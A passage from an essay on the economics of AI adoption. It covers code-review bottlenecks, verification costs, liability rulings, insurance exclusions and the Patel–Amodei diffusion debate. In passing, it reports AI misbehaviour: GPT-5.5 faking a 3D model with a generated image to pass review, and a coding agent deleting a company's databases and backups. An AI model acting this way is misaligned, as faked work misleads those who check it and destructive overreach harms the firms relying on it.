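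Progress in ordinary work may also be slower than these tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the tests with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. The length of research tasks that AI could do there with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to grade them. His comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

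METR's update included some tasks with no clear right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

### What happened when programmers produced more code

Software companies have had a checking step for years. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the program. AI has greatly increased the number of pull requests.

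*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Because developers began using AI at different times, the study could compare the change in each developer's output after they started with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

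Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The study's main estimate of the increase due to AI is smaller, about 1.46-fold, because output was also rising across the company for other reasons. Even that estimate depends partly on how much developers chose to use AI.

Pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by letting AI review the code.

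| Share of pull requests with | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

In terms of the formula, the company reduced v and risked a lower d. Errors showed no obvious increase, since the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same. But many defects never lead to a reversal, and poorly designed code can take years to cause problems. The gains were also concentrated in newer code, with AI adoption raising output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

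The company kept buying more AI despite the shortage of reviewers. Its spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Some of this spending replaced spending on Cursor, another coding tool, but Anthropic's revenue from this customer still grew much faster than the customer's output. The company had no limits on token spending, and a firm with a tighter budget might have stopped earlier.

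The open-source code that AI developers publish shows a similar fall in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with one. This gap disappears when the study weights the results by contributor. For the most automated contributors, whom the study calls "fleet operators", the human review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

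Other firms seem to have kept their reviews and accepted the delay. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose 98% and review time rose 91%, but their organizations delivered software no faster.

**From code to releases.** *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what happens after code is written. The study matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use and compared adopters with similar developers around the time of adoption. According to Quartz (2026), the data combine public GitHub data with internal Microsoft records. Commits, the small saved changes that make up a pull request, rose 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% with agents that work alone.

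The gains shrank at each later stage. LeadDev reports that developers wrote 741% more lines of code but opened only 65% more pull requests. MIT Sloan puts the increase in releases at 30%, while LeadDev and Quartz put it at 20%, perhaps because the three sources used different versions of the paper.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by people's remaining part in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. If AI effort A and human effort H have equal weight, the standard formula for output with this elasticity is

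(½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

When A and H both equal 1, output is 1. Raising A by 180%, to 2.8, raises output by 24%, and unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are only illustrative, but with this elasticity any fixed amount of human effort limits how high output can go.

The study doesn't show that review is the main bottleneck. People also have to decide what to build, test it and agree on when to release it, and a single release can contain more changes than before. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total use, and faster review can't help a firm whose customers don't want more software.

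### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as floor plans, logos, animations and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the record at 15.8% by July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that in the November 10 ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

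A 41% success rate can be enough to save money when a client can see every failure. If the check catches all errors, L no longer matters, and if redoing the project costs the same as having a person do it, AI pays when

p > (a + v) / w

Scale AI, which helped create the index, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of work and $200. At 41.3% reliability, AI would save money on that project if the AI and the check together cost less than $83. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. A client who spent the full $150 would lose money on the median project even at Fable 5.2's success rate. But $150 was a maximum, and the average project was worth almost $600. If the model did equally well on a $600 project, the client could spend up to $248 without losing money.

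Some clients already pay people to repair AI work. PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet Index* found that 36.6% of digital freelancers had been asked to fix or finish something AI had produced.

Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs. The index leaves out conversations with clients and projects that last for months. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on tests like this would not mean AI could do a whole job, because each task is well defined and largely self-contained. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, later tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

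### Checking as the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by Catalini and colleagues, argues that checking will become the scarce input as AI gets cheaper. More computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the work rises because experts are scarce and the results of longer, more complex tasks take longer to appear. On this view, chatbots and image generators succeeded early partly because users could judge the results at a glance.

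The insurer's example shows how a shortage of checkers could limit AI use. Checking a claim takes a fifth as long as handling one. With 90% reliability, a team that only checked AI's work and redid the failures it caught could process 3.6 times as many claims as before. Even with perfect AI, it could process only five times as many if people still checked every claim. If demand for checkers tripled the cost of a check to $60, the threshold in the $10,000 case would rise from 96% to 98%.

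AI also tends to improve most on work that is easy to check. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America notes that coding and math have gained the most from this training, while it is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue. AI may therefore stay unreliable longest on work that is hard to check.

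But Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI without proper checks despite the shortage, and hidden risks to build up. AI labor revenue could then keep growing quickly for a while, but fall if the hidden errors turned out to be expensive. Whether a firm takes that risk depends partly on who is legally liable for errors.

Many large companies are still cautious about what agents may do. In a November 2026 survey by PYMNTS, 89% of large American companies used AI agents, but 78% would limit them to reading company directories. Only 20% would let agents complete tasks, with or without approval. Programmers may already give agents more freedom than executives say they would allow, given the software company's falling rate of human review.

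Letting an agent act alone doesn't remove the cost of checking either. ITPro's *'Most enterprises are still unprepared to operationalize it'* describes what the research firm Forrester calls a "trust tax". A company has to log every action an agent takes and be able to defend it to an auditor, even when the agent makes no mistakes. Forrester considers this cost too high at present.

### Can AI check AI?

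If AI could do the checking, v might fall as quickly as the price of AI. Some programmers already want to remove people from code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid human review of code. Other developers insist that a person must remain accountable for each change.

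Several cheap checks can do better than one expensive check if they miss different errors. The table shows the $10,000 case at 90% reliability again, with three $2 AI checks in place of the human check. Each AI check catches 80% of errors, the same share as the person.

| Check | Errors missed | Expected cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | $230 |
| Three AI checks that err independently | 0.8% | $26 |
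| Three AI checks that all miss the same tenth of errors | 10.1% | $118 |

With independent checks, AI costs about a quarter as much as a person. But if every checker misses the same tenth of errors, AI again costs more than a person. More checkers wouldn't help, because those missed errors alone cost $100 per claim. Models may well share errors, since they learn from similar data and the same model often does both the work and the check.

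The Center for AI Safety tested this by building an AI judge for the freelance projects. The judge opened the files, inspected the work and decided whether a client would accept it. After the researchers tuned it to match human decisions on earlier models' work, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%, so at least 65% of the projects it accepted were not good enough. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. Catching this required opening the 3D model in professional software, a skill that AI judges lack for the same reason AI workers do.

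An unreliable judge can still be useful, and this one ranked the models almost correctly. The Center for AI Safety also got better results when a critic agent reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for revision. But a firm that accepts work because the critic approves it needs another way to find out how often the critic is wrong.

Checks that don't depend on a model's judgment avoid much of the problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A fairly simple program can check a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Most office work has no equivalent of a proof checker, although tests can partly check software.

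**Measuring reliability takes time.** A firm also has to estimate p. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, it needs about 300 error-free tasks in a row. For the 99.75% at which the insurer could stop checking its riskiest claims, it needs about 1,200. A large insurer could run that many in a day, but a firm that handles ten mergers a year could not.

In a takeoff, a firm that wanted proof would have to repeat the test for every new model. Old cases with known outcomes can speed this up if the model hasn't seen the outcomes in training. They help less when the agent's own decisions affect the outcome, as when it negotiates a contract. A bank that let an AI model negotiate loan terms might have to wait two years to see how many borrowers stopped paying, however quickly the model did the work.

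## Liability, insurance and regulation

Nobody can sue an AI agent for a mistake, so a firm that relies on one needs to know who will pay. Liability for the agent's errors raises their expected cost. Laws can also slow the replacement of people by banning a use of AI or by requiring a responsible human to take part.

| Effect of the law | Example | Passed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
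| Forbids a use | Illinois bans corporations from providing legal services to customers | 1917 | In force |
| Requires a responsible human | A qualified doctor must interpret every mammogram in the United States | 1992 | In force |
| Raises the expected cost of an error | EU manufacturers must compensate people injured by defective software, even without negligence | 2024 | Due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026 |

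In the cost formula for AI work, a ban makes the success rate irrelevant, a requirement for a human sets a minimum cost of checking, and liability raises the loss from a missed error. More reliable AI makes liability less of an obstacle but doesn't remove a ban or a requirement for a human.

### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could fly first and apply for the discount within 90 days. Moffatt did so, but the airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

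In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's wrong statement to a customer as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt, the customer, had to show that the airline owed customers a duty of care, that the statement was wrong, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that another page had the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

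Air Canada had to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. A liability of that size would rarely make a chatbot unprofitable. If one conversation in a thousand led to such a payment, the average cost of a conversation would rise by C$0.81, which is probably less than the cost of paying an employee to handle it.

Rare, large losses matter more than common, small ones. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes how Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sought more than $110 million from Google. The company alleges that Google's AI-written search summaries invented a lawsuit against it and that customers then canceled contracts. If one answer in ten million cost $110 million, that would add $11 to the average cost of an answer. A firm can't measure the probability of such a rare error by testing its chatbot.

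Courts in other countries have reached different results. In June 2026 a German court held Google responsible for AI summaries that falsely described two publishers as scams. According to Kumari's *Who's liable when AI gets it wrong?*, the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that users should check every answer. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim against the developer of an AI app. The app had given a wrong university address and promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was mistaken. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* explains that the promise didn't bind the developer, which had to take reasonable measures and warn users but didn't have to guarantee accuracy.

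The Hangzhou and Air Canada decisions are fairly easy to reconcile because both depended on whether the company had taken reasonable care. The Chinese developer offered a general-purpose app, while Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline's own fares. A firm that uses AI to deal with its customers is therefore more like Air Canada. The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, but according to Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026), English courts are likely to reason in much the same way.

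### Hiring software and legal advice

An AI supplier may also be liable for decisions it makes for its customers. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring software, and the employers rejected him every time, often within minutes. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how he sued Workday in 2023 instead of the employers, arguing that the company had acted as their agent under anti-discrimination laws. The court let the case go ahead on that theory. In May 2025 it also gave preliminary approval for older applicants to sue together, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, and FMG Law reports that further claims survived in June 2026.

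These rulings don't establish that Workday discriminated against anyone. But SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* notes that the court has ordered Workday to produce its customer list, and that employers could face claims of their own. An employer therefore can't assume that a lawsuit against its supplier protects it from being sued.

In professional work, a supplier might break the law even if its AI gives good advice. Nippon Life's American subsidiary sued OpenAI in March 2026 for practicing law without a license. The insurer had settled a disability claim with Graciela Dela Torre, who later used ChatGPT to try to reopen it. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT wrote two lawsuits and more than 60 filings for her, one with an invented citation (Kalish, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, 2026). It is seeking $10.3 million (The Japan News, *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S.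 Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance*, 2026).

OpenAI responded to Nippon Life's lawsuit by arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and lacks the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. The case was still pending in October. It may not settle how Illinois' 1917 ban on corporate legal services applies to AI, because Nippon Life sued under an older law written for unlicensed individuals.

These laws haven't kept AI out of the courts. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people representing themselves, which is legal. The laws have more effect on what a developer can sell. OpenAI can charge someone a subscription fee to use ChatGPT, but it would take a large legal risk by advertising a finished lawsuit for $2,000. The Japan News reports that in October 2025 OpenAI prohibited the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice and for drafting court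 documents.

A lawyer who signs AI-written work accepts responsibility for it. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers in July 2025 and removed them from the case because a filing contained citations that ChatGPT had made up.

### What suppliers' contracts leave to the customer

AI suppliers usually limit their liability to business customers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms have capped most liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and leave the customer to decide whether the AI's answers are fit for use. Both companies promise to defend business customers against some copyright claims.

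An insurer might pay $1 million a year for an agent to handle car claims, under a contract that caps the developer's liability at the same amount. If a fault in the agent led to $8 million in wrongful payments, the insurer could recover at most $1 million, even if it proved that the developer was to blame. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap. A developer that accepted unlimited liability would have to charge for it, because one such loss would equal eight years of revenue from the contract.

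The liability cap binds only the developer and its customer. A policyholder whose claim the AI agent wrongly refused never agreed to the cap and can still sue the insurer for the full loss.

### Insurers' exclusions and new AI cover

Firms normally insure against losses they can't pass to a supplier. Most policies don't mention AI, and the broker Aon estimates that such "silent" policies account for more than 90% of insured AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. A silent policy may well cover an AI error, but the firm finds out only when it makes a claim.

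In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American business insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026) describes three versions in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The widest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and advertising and personal injury, a category that includes defamation. The other two each remove part of that cover. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the exclusions apply to any model that learns from data and can create text, images, audio, video or code.

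Insurers have asked regulators for permission to use such exclusions more often than they are known to have applied them. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central. Jergler's sources expected firms to learn how widely insurers use the new wording only as the firms renew their policies.

These general liability exclusions also matter little for much office work. If an agent pays a claim twice or makes an error in a tax return, the loss is financial, and a firm would normally turn to its professional liability insurance. Some insurers want to exclude AI from that coverage too. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes proposed exclusions for any claim that results from the use of AI in any form.

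Cyber insurers have moved the other way and often state that they cover AI incidents, though sometimes with low limits. A firm with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies are also usually written for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's databases and backups in nine seconds, using a valid key that gave it too many permissions. A cyber policy might not cover such a loss because there was no intruder.

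Insurers worry most that one faulty model will cause losses at many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to AI errors. It expects to pay $100 million a year whether or not the losses are correlated. If they are independent, the total will almost always be between $70 million and $130 million. If every firm uses the same model and they all lose money together, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. An insurer with $1 billion in reserves could safely cover the independent losses but not the correlated ones.

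Specialist AI cover exists on a small scale. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that Lloyd's of London began offering cover through a startup, Armilla, in May 2025 for businesses sued over AI products that perform badly. Such limits might be enough for the insurer's claims agent, but not for a developer. Specialist AI insurers told Hindustan Times that the largest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, though these insurers have a commercial interest in high estimates.

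Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company says it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic also has enough cash to pay many ordinary claims itself, while most of its customers couldn't survive a comparable loss.

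So far there is little sign that missing insurance has held back sales. Adoption and spending both rose in 2026 while insurers were preparing exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh opposes broad exclusions and plans to advise clients who face them to change insurers. The National Law Review compares the situation with cyber risk, which insurers also covered at first without naming it in their policies, then excluded, and finally covered with separate policies. If AI follows the same course, the lack of cover will be temporary, but it may last for years.

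### Work that regulators supervise

**Hiring, credit and other high-risk uses in the EU.** The EU's AI Act allows AI to decide who gets a job interview or a loan, but classes such systems as high-risk. Suppliers must test and document these systems and design them for human oversight, and firms that use them must assign competent people to oversee them. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now August 2, 2028.

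A takeoff in early 2027 would therefore be over before most of these duties applied. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the deadline, unless their design later changes significantly. This gives firms a reason to buy early, but the exemption would help little in a takeoff, because keeping it might mean giving up large improvements.

**Medical devices.** In the United States, software that diagnoses disease generally needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For the most common type of application, the agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. Since December 2024, its final guidance has let companies get some future updates approved in advance, so they can retrain a model within agreed limits without applying again. A model that does a new job still needs a new review.

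In 2011 guidance, American regulators told banks to have important models validated by people who hadn't built them. If validation takes six months, a bank would use only pre-takeoff models throughout a six-month takeoff. The AI developer would keep its existing revenue from the bank but could sell it little of the new capability. PYMNTS reports that FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has also told firms to develop procedures for AI agents that may act beyond what the user intended.

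### Why radiologists still have jobs

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorized about 1,250 medical devices that use AI, more than three-quarters of them for radiology. Yet American programs offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology that year, 4% more than in 2024. About 37,500 radiologists were registered with Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, in 2023.

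Law is part of the reason hospitals have been slow to replace radiologists with AI. Federal rules require a licensed doctor to interpret mammograms, and that doctor must have interpreted at least 960 of them in the past two years. The FDA has authorized most radiology tools only to assist a doctor, for example by moving a scan with a suspected brain bleed to the front of the queue. A hospital that used such a tool instead of a radiologist would be responsible for a use the FDA never reviewed.

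But law can't fully explain slow adoption. In 2018 the FDA authorized a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. Eight years later, eye specialists still do much of this screening. Many radiology tools check for only one problem, while a radiologist has to notice anything unusual. Radiologists also advise other doctors and perform procedures. Hospitals have used much of the time these tools save to handle more scans.

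A responsible human can also approve far more work with AI than without it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. A trial with about 106,000 women used AI to decide which mammograms needed only one reader and to mark suspicious areas. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, but radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than in ordinary screening.

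Radiology is therefore good evidence that AI can fail to replace a profession for a decade, but weaker evidence that law was the cause. Most of the tools in that period were also much narrower than current AI models.

### How much of the economy's work the law reserves for people

A little over a fifth of American workers hold a government license. If the share is 22% and they earn a quarter more than other workers on average, they receive about 26% of all wages:

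(0.22 × 1.25) / (0.22 × 1.25 + 0.78) = 0.26

This is a rough estimate of the wage bill in jobs where the law requires a licensed person. It leaves out jobs where the law holds someone accountable but doesn't require a license, such as that of a finance chief who must certify an American listed company's accounts. But it also includes some people whose present jobs don't require the licenses they hold. A range of 20 to 30% seems reasonable.

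Occupational licensing limits AI labor revenue much less than the number of licensed workers suggests. Licensed workers include nurses, electricians and truck drivers, whose work is largely physical, so AI software couldn't do most of it even if the law allowed it. Licensing laws also reserve only some tasks within a job for license holders. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, for example, but still lets licensed therapists use AI for scheduling, billing and notes. Most office work, including programming, marketing, bookkeeping and customer support, requires no license at all.

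Suppose AI revenue would grow tenfold without legal limits, with customers' spending spread across jobs in proportion to wages. If the law kept AI out of every licensed job, revenue would still grow 7.4-fold, ending up about a quarter lower than without legal limits. If the law instead required licensed workers to do only a fifth of their work themselves and AI did the rest, revenue would grow about 9.5-fold. Legal limits would affect hospitals and law firms much more than AI developers.

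### Ceiling or delay?

A ban caps AI revenue from a particular job at a fixed level until lawmakers or courts change it. Requiring a responsible human also caps revenue, but the cap rises as AI helps each person check work faster. Liability mostly delays revenue, because firms can start using AI for risky work once errors are rare enough or insurance is available. Licensed jobs account for only about a quarter of wages, so the law mainly delays total AI labor revenue.

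Courts are unlikely to clarify who is liable for a new kind of AI agent during a six-month takeoff, so firms that wait for them would buy nothing in that time. Moffatt waited fifteen months for a decision against Air Canada over a few hundred dollars, and Mobley's case against Workday was still undecided more than three years after he sued.

Governments can act faster when they want to. In spring 2020, American states relaxed licensing rules within weeks so that doctors could treat patients in other states during the pandemic. A government that feared losing business to other countries might relax its rules on AI as quickly, though a serious accident could lead to new bans just as fast.

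Clearer rules could also speed up purchases, even if they were no looser. The legal and compliance staff who review a new AI tool often have to judge legal risks that no court has ruled on. Insurers could make these reviews easier, since Hindustan Times reports that they often test an AI system for errors before covering it. If customers and regulators accepted one insurer's test, firms would not each have to repeat it, although the insurer would have to test every new model.

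## Whether more capable AI would spread faster

Some obstacles to adoption exist only because today's AI is worse than a good employee. For example, an insurer's staff check an AI agent's work because it makes mistakes, and they build special connections to the claims system because the agent can't yet be trusted to use the same software they do. During a takeoff, AI would make fewer mistakes and get better at using that software. If that removed most of the adoption lag, revenue could follow capability closely, and premise 4 of the argument would fail.

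### Patel's comparison with hiring

Economists call the spread of a technology through an economy "diffusion". Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls appeals to slow diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He thinks people use them to avoid admitting that AI models lack abilities that most jobs require.

Patel compares AI with a new employee. An AI could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes and pick up whatever other copies of the same model had learned there. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but a firm could copy a model it had already vetted. Firms hire people all the time despite these problems, so, he argues, they should take on capable AI even more readily. Patel also quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asks how skilled immigrants fit into the economy immediately if new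 workers take so long to integrate.

Hiring is certainly fast enough to keep up with a takeoff. American employers hire about five million people a month, mostly to replace people who have left. If a third of those jobs were desk jobs and AI filled all of them, it would hold ten million jobs after six months, without any layoffs. But AI can fill a vacancy only if it can do the whole job. If a tool does a third of a clerk's tasks, the firm still has to find someone for the rest and reorganize the work. Patel's comparison therefore applies to AI that firms can't yet buy, which is largely his point.

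His use of revenue as evidence is weaker. Patel wrote that developers' revenue was four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) too low because models were far less capable than knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together earned about $17.7 billion in 2025. If knowledge workers earn $20 to $50 trillion, they earned 1,100 to 2,800 times as much as the two companies. By early autumn 2026 the companies' combined run rate was around $130 billion, which reduced the ratio to roughly 150 to 380. The reasoning is also circular, because low revenue is evidence that models lack ability only if firms would quickly buy more capable ones.

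### Amodei's reply

When Patel put this view to Amodei in February 2026, he answered that diffusion is real and not only a result of what models can't do. Amodei said that model capabilities are growing on one fast exponential and that their spread through the economy follows on another. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast". Even with AI equal to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", he said, revenue might grow three- to tenfold a year.

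His best evidence is that large companies adopt Claude Code many months after startups do. Both use the same model, so limits in its ability don't easily explain the delay. They may explain part of it, because large companies have more old code. In He and colleagues' study, AI raised output much more in newer code than in older code.

Amodei also guessed that Anthropic's growth would slow somewhat in 2026 from its usual tenfold a year, but its run rate rose from about $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months, a pace of about fourteenfold a year. This suggests that his limits may be too cautious, though they applied to revenue already in the hundreds of billions, which no developer has yet reached.

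Amodei and Patel disagree less than the word "cope" implies. Amodei said deployment was held back partly because models weren't reliable enough at using a computer, and agreed that the "country of geniuses" did not exist yet. Patel accepted that diffusion might slow capable AI slightly.

**Patel's later views.** In December 2025 Patel expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do. By November 2026 he had become much more optimistic. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He still considers present models limited, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor". If he is right on both counts, revenue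 might lag while AI improved mainly at research, then jump once models could learn ordinary jobs.

AI that learned on the job could also make firms more careful about adopting it. Patel points out in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a customer can now start a programming project with one developer's tool and finish it with another's. Once a model had spent months learning a firm's work, replacing it would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one. He expects firms to foresee this dependence and try to avoid it. He also thinks developers might withhold their best models from firms that don't let them train on the firms' work. A bank's lawyers would need time to consider such terms, so learning on the job, the ability Patel considers most important, could delay the first purchase.

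### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society as electricity and the internet did. They call such technologies normal, in contrast to the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. Narayanan gave a talk at Stanford in May 2026 whose abstract starts from the view that the true bottlenecks lie "downstream of capabilities" and that AI's effects will take decades to unfold (SUpost, 2026).

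Their framework separates invention, such as a new language model, from innovation, such as a code editor built on it, and places diffusion after both. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption, when individuals try the product, and adaptation, when work changes around it. Benchmarks measure only invention, so a jump in scores may not affect the economy for a long time.

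The slides also state that "adoption happens at human speed". About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, which would raise labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures fit Patel's explanation equally well, since people may use AI for so few hours because it can't do more of their work. Hours of use are also a poor measure of how much work people hand over to agents.

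The thesis doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that readers drawn to the thesis by disappointment with GPT-5 may have misunderstood it. But in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example because AI begins to improve itself. A software takeoff would be such a discontinuity, so the slow spread of electricity doesn't establish what would happen in one.

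Narayanan takes self-improving AI seriously but thinks no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, because decisions, testing, evaluation and changes of process have to happen outside the laboratory, according to a summary of his talk by Downes (2026). His argument is against sudden change and leaves room for fast growth. In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan says he expects AI to do any task that someone can specify precisely. People would keep the work that nobody has specified, including deciding what to do next, because handing it over would bring unknown risks. Developers could earn enormous sums from the specified tasks alone, so the disagreement over AI labor revenue is mostly about timing.

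Developers might get around slow adoption by offering AI that works like a remote employee, having AI do the integration, selling to new firms instead of established ones, or concentrating on a few very large customers.

### AI workers that use ordinary software

AI that could use a firm's programs through the same screens as a remote employee would need no special connection to the firm's databases. Amodei described to Patel how such an AI could edit Patel's podcast. It would watch old episodes, read viewers' comments, study the history of edits and ask Patel's staff questions. Amodei recalled that models' scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from perhaps 15% to between 65 and 70% in fifteen months, but said that reliability still had to improve.

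Patel replied that good computer use wouldn't be enough. When he asks models to pick the best clips from a transcript, they do a "seven-out-of-ten job", and he can't coach them to improve as he would a person. He still hires people for such tasks, even though they involve only text. Amodei answered that models can learn from what they read while working, and that a million tokens can hold days of human learning. A video editor six months into the job has had far more than that.

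Even if AI overcame both problems, the firm would still have to decide what to let it do. A new payments clerk may get access to the bank account in the first week, because a clerk can make relatively few payments before someone notices a mistake, whereas an AI worker could make thousands in that time. PYMNTS found in November 2026 that only a fifth of large American companies would let agents complete tasks at all. More capable AI might make managers less worried about mistakes, but it could also do more damage if it misused its access.

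Being able to vet one copy of a model and then make more would help firms less in a takeoff than in ordinary times, because new models would keep arriving and each would need vetting. But once a firm had approved a model, it could go from one copy to a thousand in a day, which no employer can do with people. Revenue from that firm would be almost nothing for a few months and then rise very steeply, so vetting would cause the delay described at the beginning rather than limit how fast revenue could grow.

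### AI that does the integration

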